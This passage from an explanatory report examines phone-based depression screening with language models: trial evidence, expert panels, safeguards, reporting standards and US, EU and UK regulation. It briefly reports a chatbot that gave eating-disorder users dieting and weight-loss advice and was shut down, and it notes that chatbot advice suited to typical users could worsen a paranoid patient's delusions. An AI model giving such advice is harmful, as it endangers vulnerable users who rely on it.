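*Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) reports that neither automated feedback message significantly reduced depression or increased the use of services. An earlier trial by Batterham and colleagues also found no evidence that feedback reduced symptoms or led people to get care.

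The DISCOVER result is discouraging for phone-based screening because the trial's flags were much more accurate. Diagnostic interviews found that 62% of its participants had major depression, compared with 25% of the people flagged by the phone test in the general-population example. If an online message doesn't help a group in which most people are depressed, it is unlikely to help one in which only a quarter are.

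Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, looked for harm in 948 of the participants. Feedback did not increase the share of people who received a depression diagnosis or treatment without meeting the criteria for major depression. It also did not worsen depression or worry about symptoms, but suicidal thoughts after one month were an exception to these findings.

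| Group | Suicidal thoughts worse after one month |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.4% |
| Tailored feedback | 8.1% |
| Standard feedback | 12.3% |

If the difference is real, the standard message made suicidal thoughts worse for about one person in 17. But the team made 16 comparisons between the feedback groups and the control group, and if these were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time. The difference was no longer significant at six months. The analysis also left out people who hadn't opened or properly read their feedback, which could have made the groups less comparable. The result is a reason to measure suicidal thoughts in any trial of a phone-based test, but it doesn't establish that feedback is dangerous.

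Everyone in DISCOVER answered the PHQ-9, including the control group, who were not given their result. When Sikorski's team interviewed 26 participants, people in all three groups said they began to recognise their depression while answering the questions. The questions may therefore have helped the control group too, which would make feedback look less useful than it is. A passive phone test would spare people from answering distressing questions, but they would also lose any benefit of answering them.

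The trial also randomised only people with high scores, so it can't show what happens to a depressed person who is told that nothing is wrong.

### Why expert panels disagree about screening

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression. *American Family Physician* reprinted this recommendation unchanged in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026). In 2023, the panel also recommended screening for anxiety for the first time, but only for people aged 19 to 64, according to AAFP's *Task Force Recommends Screening Adults for Anxiety, Depression* (2023). It found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults for anxiety.

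By contrast, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends against giving all adults a depression questionnaire with a cut-off score, because the evidence suggests little or no effect on health (*Depression in Adults (Update)*, 2025). The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend screening adults for depression in its 2020 review either.

USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) summarises the 17 trials, with 18,437 participants, on which the American case for depression screening rests. About six months after screening, people in the screened groups had 40% lower odds of depression. If 20% of a comparison group were depressed at that point, about 13% of the screened group would be. However, the average fall in symptom scores was small and could have been due to chance.

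Only four of the 17 trials had a comparison group that was not screened. In the others, everyone answered the questionnaire, but only one group's clinicians saw the results. Most of the programmes also added support, such as staff who followed up with patients. Women made up 93% of the participants, partly because seven of the trials took place during pregnancy or after childbirth.

Brett Thombs of McGill University, a senior author of the pooled PHQ-9 studies, has long argued that such trials don't test screening itself. In a 2014 review, he and his colleagues said a fair test should randomise people before screening them, exclude anyone already known to have depression, and offer both groups the same treatment. Otherwise, a programme could appear to work because it improved care for patients whose doctors already knew they were depressed. The group found no trial that met these conditions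 and showed a benefit.

The American panel could reply that it makes sense to test screening and support together, because nobody should screen people without following them up. The panel recommends further evaluation and, if appropriate, treatment for people who screen positive. It also relies on good evidence that therapy and antidepressants work. Thombs's group doubts that this evidence applies to people found by screening, who may have milder symptoms than those who seek help.

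The case for anxiety screening relies even more on this kind of indirect evidence. The review commissioned by the American panel found only two trials of anxiety screening, and neither showed a benefit.

Canada calls its recommendation strong even though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. One plausible justification is that if nobody can show that questionnaires help, the time spent on them and on false alarms is better spent on people who have asked for help. The recommendation doesn't apply to people who seek care because of symptoms of depression, according to *Depression in Adults (update)*, a summary for clinicians from the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care.

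The two panels disagree largely because they answer different questions. The American trials suggest that a clinic can reduce depression if it screens people and has staff to follow them up. The Canadian panel asks whether adding a questionnaire to ordinary care is enough, and finds no good evidence that it is. A phone app that only displays a result is closer to the Canadian case. Even in a well-staffed clinic, replacing the PHQ-9 with a less accurate phone test would probably reduce any benefit.

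There is little evidence on whether depression screening causes harm. Only one of the screening trials that the American panel reviewed set out to measure harm. It included 462 women who had recently given birth and recorded no adverse events. The panel also found little evidence on how often to screen, so its recommendation cannot be used to justify scoring people every week.

### After a wrong "all clear"

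Nobody appears to have measured what people with depression do after a phone-based test wrongly clears them. The best available evidence comes from cancer screening.

*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, a 2015 review, cites some women who developed breast cancer after a clear mammogram and said they were slow to seek help partly because the result had reassured them too much. They gave this explanation after their diagnosis, so they may have overestimated how much the mammogram had influenced them.

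*Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* (2016) asked people in focus groups how a negative result would affect them. Many thought it might lead other people, but not themselves, to delay seeing a doctor. Some admitted they might play down symptoms for a while but still expected to see a doctor if the symptoms continued. However, people can't always predict how they will behave when ill.

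Evidence on trust and legal claims is also limited. In 2000, Petticrew and colleagues reviewed research on missed cases in screening programmes for Britain's National Health Service. They concluded that missed cases were likely to lead to legal action and might reduce public confidence, but they found little research on the psychological effects.

Ireland's cervical screening programme later showed how serious the consequences can be. In 2018, it emerged that the programme had failed to tell most of more than 200 women with cervical cancer about reviews that had questioned their earlier test results. One of them, Vicky Phelan, settled a claim against a laboratory for €2.5 million. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, so we can't infer how people would react if a programme disclosed missed cases promptly. So many women asked for repeat tests that a large backlog built up, so the news didn't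 simply put them off screening.

The findings on delay apply only partly to depression. Someone with early bowel cancer may feel well, so a negative result fits their experience, whereas a depressed person already feels bad and might dismiss a negative result. But depression can make people feel that they don't deserve help or that asking for it would be pointless, and a negative result could seem to confirm this.

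Frequent results could make false reassurance worse. People in the bowel screening study expected continuing symptoms to overcome the reassurance from a single test, but an app that showed "no sign of depression" every week would keep renewing that reassurance.

Legal claims over missed depression may be harder to bring than claims over missed cancer. A laboratory can re-examine an old cervical sample, but an app may have deleted the data behind its result. A claimant would also have to show that the result caused a delay in seeking help, when many people with depression delay anyway.

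### Mindstrong

Mindstrong, an American company founded in 2014, was the best-known attempt to build a mental health business on phone behaviour data, and raised about $160 million. It claimed that the way people typed, tapped and scrolled could reveal changes in their mental state, possibly before they noticed them. Its researchers recorded timing and patterns rather than the words people typed, and used conventional machine learning, not language models.

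The evidence was much weaker than the publicity suggested. In 2018, Paul Dagum, one of the founders, published a study of 27 young adults in which patterns of phone use predicted scores on tests of memory, attention and other mental abilities. The study did not measure depression or anxiety. Dagum also had a very large number of possible patterns to choose from, which makes it easy to find strong correlations by chance in such a small group.

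Mindstrong later offered therapy and psychiatric care by phone and video. It stopped treating patients in 2023, and the mental health company SonderMind bought its technology. The closure doesn't prove that the idea was wrong, but Mindstrong does not appear to have published a randomised trial showing that its phone measures improved anyone's health. Outsiders still couldn't tell how often its warnings were right, despite nine years of work and a great deal of money.

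### Chatbots with access to health data

Language models now receive health data more through general assistants than through specialised apps. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The same month, Anthropic announced connections between Claude and health data on iPhones and Android phones. Google had already begun testing a Fitbit coach based on its Gemini models. The wearable makers Oura and Whoop have also added chatbots that discuss users' sleep and activity.

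These companies present their assistants as help with understanding health data, not as tests for depression. A user can still connect a month of sleep and step data and ask, "Do I seem depressed?" If the assistant answers, it makes the same kind of estimate as the models in the zero-shot tests, regardless of its terms of use. Today's models are newer than most of those tested, so their accuracy may differ.

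Unlike a test that only reads phone data, a chatbot can also ask questions. It could ask Mara what happened on day 8, learn about her ankle and revise its answer. It could also take her through the PHQ-9, which would be more accurate than guessing her score from her steps. Apple already has access to the phone's movement and sleep data, but since 2023 it has offered the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 in its Health app so that people can report their symptoms directly.

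None of these companies appears to have published the sensitivity and specificity of its assistant for detecting depression or anxiety from phone or wearable data. OpenAI's published mental health figures concern conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it reported how often its models responded to such conversations as intended. Those figures don't measure how often an assistant misses depression in someone who only asks about their sleep.

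### Apps that would act on predictions

Columbia University Irving Medical Center plans an app for teenagers that would respond automatically when it predicts low mood. Isaac Treves, who led the study behind it, hopes it can deliver "just-in-time interventions" and prevent depressive episodes. Accurate predictions would not show that these interventions help.

An unnecessary prompt to think more positively is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary medical appointment, so more false alarms could be acceptable in the app than in a screening service. But a prompt can be unhelpful even when the prediction is right. A teenager who is miserable because classmates are bullying her may need an adult to step in, and a prompt to think more positively could make her feel that her attitude is the problem.

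Light digital support may not be harmless. An American trial involved 18,882 adults whose answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question suggested a higher risk of suicide. USPSTF reports that those offered a short online course in coping skills had a 29% higher rate of suicide attempts than those who received usual care. The course and participants were very different from Columbia's planned app and its users, so the result doesn't predict harm from the app. It does mean that a trial should measure self-harm as well as mood.

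Treves's team could test the prompts by randomising whether the app sends one each time it predicts a low mood. Comparing how the teenagers felt after a prompt with how they felt without one would show whether the prompts helped in the short term. To find out whether the prompts prevented depressive episodes, the team would need to follow separate groups with and without the app for months.

In September 2026, the University of Southern California announced a project that aims to build a system to predict depression, suicide risk and resilience. Researchers will collect data on brain activity, sleep and smartphone use from students with depression, according to Keck School of Medicine's *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression* (2026). Because these students already have depression, the results will be more relevant to monitoring than to screening.

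### What companies can learn from their users

A company with a million users can learn things that a trial of 120 patients can't, such as how many people stop using the app, which phones fail to record data and whether an update doubles the number of flags. It may also hear about harms too rare to appear in a small trial.

Missed cases are much harder to detect. In the example of 10,000 adults, the phone test wrongly clears 250 people with depression. Some will never learn that their result was wrong, and others will delete the app without telling the company. A survey of cleared users would mostly reach the 6,750 people whom the test cleared correctly, so their satisfaction could make the test look excellent.

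False alarms are easier to notice, but complaints don't measure them reliably either. Someone who was well when the app flagged her may decide that it caught something early and leave a good review. Someone flagged during a bad fortnight may do the same if she feels better a month later and credits the app.

A company could estimate how many cases it misses by arranging diagnostic interviews with a random sample of the people it clears. With 500 interviews, it would expect to find about 18 people with depression. It could then estimate that the test had missed between about 140 and 370 people with depression among all 7,000 cleared, and that its sensitivity was between about 67% and 84%. These ranges are wide, but without such interviews, neither the company nor its users can know whether the app misses a tenth of people with depression or half of them.

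## Safeguards and evaluation standards

A company can interview a sample of the users its app cleared to learn how many cases the app misses, but it finds these errors only after they have happened. Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong estimate. The table lists seven safeguards and the closest evidence on each. None of that evidence comes from a phone-based screening service that tried the safeguard with the public.

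| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| A "cannot tell" result | Estimates from thin or unusual data | An autism diagnosis aid used with 425 children |
| No "low risk" message | False reassurance | Focus groups on bowel screening |
| Questionnaire, then interview | False alarms | Accuracy studies of two questionnaires in sequence |
| Staff for urgent cases | A suicidal person whom nobody contacts | Danish trials of nurses who monitored patients |
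| Data shown beside the summary | Wrong numbers and unsupported conclusions | Interviews with eight clinicians |
| A way for the patient to add context | Injury or night work mistaken for illness | Users who spotted errors in a stress chatbot's records |
| Checks after updates | Unnoticed changes in accuracy | Comparisons of models on recorded data |

### When an app should give no estimate

A screening app that must always produce a score would give one even to a user whose phone had been off for nine days of the fortnight. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) recommends that language models withhold output when their confidence is low. It cites a test in which Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, became more accurate once researchers set a minimum confidence level, though the model was reading descriptions of symptoms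 rather than phone data.

Letting a tool withhold a result when it is uncertain can leave many cases unidentified. Megerian and colleagues (2022) compared results from Canvas Dx, an American aid for diagnosing autism in young children, with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children. The device gave a definite answer for only 135 of them. It identified 63 of the 64 autistic children in that group, a sensitivity of 98%, but those 63 were only 52% of the 122 autistic children in the study.

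Accuracy figures that leave out the "cannot tell" results can be misleading. Suppose the phone test from the general-population example gives no estimate for 50% of depressed people, who leave more gaps in their data, and 30% of everyone else. Among the people who do get an estimate, its sensitivity and specificity are still 75%.

| Result | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
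| Flagged | 375 | 1,575 | 19% |
| Cannot tell | 500 | 2,700 | 16% |
| Cleared | 125 | 4,725 | 3% |

The developer could truthfully report a sensitivity of 75% among people who got an estimate, although the test flagged only 37.5% of all depressed people. On these assumptions, someone with a "cannot tell" result is almost as likely to be depressed as someone the test flagged. The app should send both groups a questionnaire.

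Unusual data is harder to recognise than missing days, which are easy to count. Mara's record is complete, so a rule about gaps would miss her ankle injury. A rule about sudden changes would detect it, because her step count fell from 6,870 to 2,310 overnight. But a bereavement can cause an equally sudden drop, so the app would have to ask her what happened.

### What to tell people without a flag

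The simplest protection against false reassurance is never to display "low risk" or a green tick. The app could instead state that it cannot rule out depression, and that anyone who feels low should seek help whatever their phone data look like. This may not be enough, because users who know that the app alerts people who seem depressed may be reassured when they receive no alert.

A service could avoid giving anyone a negative result from phone data alone by sending everyone a PHQ-9 every three months and using phone data only to decide who should get the next one early. In the general-population example, the phone test misses 250 depressed people. The routine questionnaire would detect about 212 of them within three months if the two tests' errors are independent. Phone data would then be needed only to speed up detection, which is a more modest use and may be feasible.

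### From a flag to a person

Confirming each flag with a questionnaire and then an interview reduces false alarms. Of the 3,000 people the phone test flags, about 976 would also score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Half-hour interviews would take 488 hours for this group, compared with 1,500 hours for all 3,000. The service should probably book these interviews itself. The DISCOVER trial left that step to the people it flagged and found no benefit, while the American screening trials with better results mostly added follow-up staff.

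Using the PHQ-9 also creates a duty that collecting phone data does not, because some users will report suicidal thoughts in response to its ninth question, possibly at night. If 5% of the 3,000 flagged people did so, 150 would need a prompt response from someone trained to judge the danger. A developer without such staff could use the PHQ-8, which omits the question. That would avoid collecting answers that nobody reads, but it would also remove the only direct question about suicide.

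In November 2025, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed a button that connects users to emergency services or other support with a single tap. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee also wanted patients to agree on a plan with their clinician in case their symptoms got worse. A button is cheap and worth having, but a severely depressed person may not press it.

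### Checking and correcting the record

Showing the daily figures beside a summary lets a clinician check the summary's numbers and notice missing days, but Englhardt and colleagues did not measure how many errors their clinicians caught this way. A better test would be to give two groups of clinicians the same flawed summaries, show the daily figures to only one group, and count the errors each group finds.

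The phone data can't show that Mara sprained her ankle, however it is displayed, so she needs a way to add this information. She could mark day 8 and type "sprained ankle". Unlike a conventional model, a language model could take this note into account, which may be one of the better reasons to use one.

Letting users explain flagged behaviour could also hide real illness. A depressed man might write "just busy at work" and believe it, and a model that accepted every explanation would clear him. It would be safer to let a note accompany an estimate or prompt a questionnaire, but never cancel a flag. Developers could test how easily explanations change their model's estimates by adding true and false ones to recorded cases. Corrections also have to reach every copy of the estimate. If the clinic has already filed "PHQ-9: 13 (moderate)", editing the app's record won't change the patient's medical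 notes.

### After an update

An app's accuracy can change when a phone maker alters how often a sensor takes readings, or when a provider replaces its language model. Two sizes of Qwen3 performed very differently in Feng and colleagues' zero-shot tests, which shows how drastic such a change can be.

*Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar, 2023) describes how NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, had to shut down a chatbot that had given users advice on dieting and weight loss. The company that supplied the chatbot had added an AI component without the charity's administrative staff knowing.

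A developer can reduce this risk by fixing the model version and running each new version on the same stored records before release. After release, it can track the share of users the app flags. With 10,000 users, a rise from 30% to 33% would be far too large to be due to chance, although exam season might explain it.

The app can become less accurate even if the share of people it flags stays the same. For example, if an update cut sensitivity from 75% to 50% and raised the false-alarm rate from 25% to about 28%, the app would still flag 3,000 people, but missed cases would double from 250 to 500. Only checks on people the app did not flag would reveal this.

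### What experts have recommended

Many of these safeguards follow from broader expert advice. Lawrence and colleagues want developers to set thresholds for accuracy and consistency in advance and hold back any model that falls short. They also want developers to compare models with human clinicians as well as earlier models, obtain informed consent, and involve people with mental health problems throughout.

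The paper's own evidence gives reason for caution about using language models for assessment. Med-PaLM 2 had a specificity of 98% for possible post-traumatic stress disorder but a sensitivity of only 30%, so it missed 70% of cases. The paper rates six of nine risks as "higher" when language models assess people, yet it calls assessment one of their most promising uses. All six authors worked at Google as employees or contractors, which may explain some of the optimism but doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

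*Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho, 2021) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing feedback from the group. Twenty-four people gave interviews, and 17 rated the final statements. Only two of the 17 were on the panel because they had a mental illness themselves.

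The panel strongly agreed that 21 of the 24 statements were necessary, but strongly agreed on the feasibility of only nine. For example, it thought that reviewing tools after launch and reporting harm were necessary, but was less confident that developers could do so. It also wanted consent forms that an 11-year-old could read and that explain both what data a company collects and what it can infer from the data.

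The panel agreed strongly that companies may share "nonidentifying" raw data without consent. One panellist objected that raw data cannot be non-identifying, and later re-identification tests on phone data largely support that objection.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) discuss chatbots in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*. A language model tends to give the response that suits a typical person, but psychiatric patients may interpret it differently. For example, if a man with untreated paranoia tells a chatbot that a cartel is after him, advice to go into hiding could make his delusion worse, even though it would suit someone in real danger. Garcia and colleagues argue that further training can reduce the problem but cannot eliminate it, because some patients will always be unusual even for their diagnosis.

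The same phone behaviour can mean different things for different people, so the mismatch begins before anyone reads the output. Garcia and colleagues consider continuous phone monitoring as a way to give chatbots more context, but warn that it threatens privacy and could distress people with paranoid symptoms.

Garcia and colleagues propose Dynamic Contextual Certification, which approves a tool only for a particular use with a particular group. Developers start with closely supervised use in a low-risk setting, then test the tool in each similar group of patients. Use expands only where the results support it, and regulators can withdraw approval if problems emerge later. For example, evidence from nurses using an app to monitor patients with depression would not justify approving it to screen students. Garcia and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they leave open how to evaluate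 and repair a complex model after it fails.

Several Delphi panellists thought requiring "continual review" would be too burdensome, whereas Garcia and colleagues hold that certification never ends. These positions differ less in practice, because both would re-evaluate a tool after a substantial update or a move to a new setting, and developers can plan for those events.

### Reporting and appraisal standards

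Researchers have also agreed on what studies of medical AI should report. Most of these standards are checklists that set no minimum performance, so a paper can satisfy every item even if its model is useless. The reported details do make it easier for readers to recognise such a model.

| Standard | Used for | Points that matter most for phone-based screening |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reports on building or testing a prediction model | Who supplied data, how the team handled gaps, calibration, results for different groups |
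| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Reports on language models in health care | Exact model version, prompts and settings, how people judged the output |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reports on diagnostic accuracy | The reference diagnosis, full counts of right and wrong results, inconclusive results |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Readers who appraise a prediction model | Whether the choice of people, measures, outcome or analysis could distort the results |
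| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reports on early use in real care | How clinicians used the advice, when they overrode it, errors and harm |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports on randomised trials | Software version, handling of poor data, analysis of errors |

Applying the standards would have answered some of the questions that earlier studies left open. For example, STARD-AI calls for a table comparing a system's classifications with the true outcomes, which would show how often OAK-Mind detects worsening depression. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would question Feng and colleagues' results because the same students supplied both the training and test data.

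Sensor-based tools need another kind of check, because errors can arise before the data reaches a model. The V3 framework divides this check into three steps. For a measure of sleep, for example, verification tests whether the phone correctly logs when its screen is on. Analytical validation tests whether a long period with the screen off matches sleep recorded by laboratory equipment. Clinical validation tests whether the resulting sleep measure is related to depression in the people the tool is for. Most studies in this field go straight to clinical validation. V3+ adds a fourth step, which tests whether the intended users can use the tool properly.

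### What published studies report

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a 2026 review by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues in *JMIR AI*, examined 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024. All used language models to detect mental health conditions from text, and two-thirds used posts from social media or online forums. The review therefore doesn't measure the quality of research on phone behaviour data, but many of the same research communities work on both kinds of data.

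| What the paper reported | Share of the 201 studies |
|---|---|
| Standard classification scores, such as accuracy or sensitivity | 93% |
| Number of participants | 39% |
| Use of recognised psychiatric tools or classifications | 32% |
| Any demographic information about participants | 21% |
| Labels provided by trained clinicians | 8.5% |
| Systematic validation in a realistic clinical setting | None |

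Researchers nearly always reported how well the model scored, but they often did not report whose data it had used or how they defined "depressed". Some studies labelled people by keywords in their posts or by the forum they posted in, and a clinic can learn almost nothing from a high score for reproducing such labels.

Bleuze and colleagues found that 82% of the papers they reviewed mentioned bias or clinical usefulness. They divided the work into five stages, from choosing the problem to using the finished system, and only 20% of papers raised these issues at three or more stages. Just five mentioned fairness between groups. Only 38% had an author with a medical affiliation, and those papers tended to use better sources, such as clinical interviews.

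One researcher extracted the information from the papers, so some of the counts may be slightly off. Most of the studies used BERT and related models, which are much older than today's chatbots. This makes the accuracy results more outdated than the findings about reporting habits, because those habits depend on researchers and journals.

Every screening test works better for some groups than others, but a test with a small, known gap can still help people in all of them. Bleuze and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no biased system can be clinically useful. However, a clinic can allow for a gap only if the developer has measured it, and few of these studies measured it.

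### Where American law draws the line

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Congress exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also exempted some decision support for health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The second exemption doesn't cover software for patients or software that analyses patterns from a system that acquires signals. Two weeks of phone sensor data may count as such a pattern.

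The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not ask for public comment and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation". The FDA will also be more lenient towards some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

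*Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, advises companies that make wellness products to keep their claims to general wellness and avoid references to specific diseases. But avoiding the word "depression" may not be enough. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that an app's functions or its reliance on unvalidated data can also bring it under FDA oversight.

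The FDA's advisers came closest to discussing phone-based screening at their November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health. They discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with diagnosed depression. The FDA then asked what would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription and it diagnosed depression by itself.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee was more comfortable with treatment of mild symptoms than of moderate or severe depression. It wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and suggested that an autonomous device may need to show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. It also wanted analyses to consider false negatives, which many phone studies barely discuss. The committee's advice to the FDA is not binding. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according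 to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), so much of the discussion does not cover people who ask a general chatbot whether their step count suggests depression.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after launch. The agency received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The paper, which creates no new duties, proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A screening app that sends results straight to the public would score high on independence, and a missed case could do serious harm.

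Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot under which medical AI can reach patients before its makers have proved it safe. According to Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026), the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by late September 2026, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

Some US states have restricted the use of AI in mental health care. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", which on a plain reading would cover estimating depression from phone data. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Nevada bans AI systems designed to provide care that would require a mental health licence if a person provided it. Utah takes a lighter approach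 and requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear how courts would apply them to a screening tool that does not converse with users.

### European and British rules

EU device law classifies software partly by the harm that a wrong result could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. AI in such a device also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the developer must manage risks, keep logs, document its data and enable human oversight. The Act also requires that the people overseeing the system can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness alone will not prevent this overreliance.

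The Act originally said the high-risk rules would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed relying more on the device rules instead. The device rules apply in any case, but a developer planning a launch in 2027 or 2028 needs to check which date applies for the high-risk rules.

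Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned universities and employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, typing patterns count as biometric data, and the exception does not cover systems that detect depression at work or in education. A university app that analysed students' typing could therefore be illegal in the EU, while one that used only step counts might not be.

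*Blocking the Reflection* (Verhees, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one language-model system for individual clinical decisions was classed as an EU medical device in January 2026, and that it was not specific to mental health.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025. A tool's purpose and what its software does determine whether it counts as a medical device. Software that estimates depression probably would, but a mood diary may not. Makers can still register many software devices without an outside assessment because these are in the lowest risk class, though the MHRA plans to move more of them into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. A company that wants to sell its tool to the National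 Health Service is also expected to meet the evidence standards of NICE, the body that advises the service on treatments and technology.

### One app under these rules

A hypothetical app sends two weeks of an adult's phone data to a commercial language model, then displays "signs of moderate depression" or "no signs of depression". Its maker wants to sell it to the public and is considering three other versions.

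| Version | United States | EU and Britain | Illinois therapy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the user a depression result | Probably a device | Probably a device | Could count as unlicensed diagnosis |
| Gives a clinician a summary and estimate | Possibly a device, because it analyses sensor patterns | Probably a device | A therapist probably could not use the estimate |
| Uses phone data to decide when to send a PHQ-9 | Probably a device, because it looks for depression | Probably a device | Unclear |
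| Shows steps, sleep and screen time without mentioning illness | Probably a wellness product | Probably not a device | Probably not covered |

The table shows a weakness in rules that depend on a product's stated purpose. A maker could keep its screening model, rename the output an "energy and connection score", and argue that the app only promotes wellness. Users might still read a low score as depression and a high one as a sign that they don't have it. They would have less protection than users of the version that names the condition.

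Under the standards, the maker would need several studies if it chose the first version. It would first check the phone measures, including on cheap phones and with people who work at night. It would then test accuracy in ordinary adults, using diagnostic interviews and not just the PHQ-9. To measure a sensitivity of about 75% to within five percentage points, it would need about 288 people with depression. Where 10% of people are depressed, that means interviewing about 2,880 people. A margin of ten points would take about 720 interviews, still almost nine times the average number of participants in phone studies.

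The next step would be a small study in a few clinics to see how people use the results and what goes wrong. A randomised trial would make sense only after that. The maker would have to keep the same version of the language model throughout, or show that each new version performs at least as well. This could be the hardest condition to meet, because commercial providers often retire models within a couple of years and a trial can easily take longer.

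### The cost of waiting

All this takes time, and many people currently get no help. Lawrence and colleagues cite an average delay of 11 years in the United States between the first symptoms of a mental health problem and treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. If strict rules keep a carefully tested app off the market, some people will use an untested chatbot instead.

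Digital tools can bring more people into care. Verhees and colleagues point to Limbic, a chatbot through which people refer themselves for therapy. In an observational study of 129,400 patients in England, Habicht and colleagues (2024) found that referrals rose by 15% in services that used Limbic and by 6% in similar services that did not. Unlike an app that estimates depression in the background, Limbic questions people who have already sought help and directs them to a service that can treat them.

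Garcia and colleagues answer the objection about delay by citing the severity of the possible harm and the difficulty of regaining patients' trust. That argument is stronger for chatbots that talk to people in crisis than for an app that occasionally sends a questionnaire. For phone-based screening, a better answer is that appointments are usually the scarce resource, and a poor test wastes them.

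In the general-population example, a service with only 500 interviews to offer would reach about 125 people with depression if it interviewed those flagged by the phone test, and about 193 if it used the PHQ-9 instead. Interviewing people who are positive on both tests would raise the number to about 327, which is a good reason to use phone data. But if the model has only learned to reproduce the questionnaire's results, the number would stay at about 193. Raising the PHQ-9 cut-off might also bring a similar benefit to combining the tests.

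Nobody can tell which of these cases applies without interviewing people, so skipping the evaluation could leave more people with depression without help. Evaluation also need not delay the app for everyone. A health service that can't introduce it everywhere at once could randomly choose which clinics get it first, then compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting. The first clinics would get the app as soon as the service could supply it, and the rest would get it only if it had helped.
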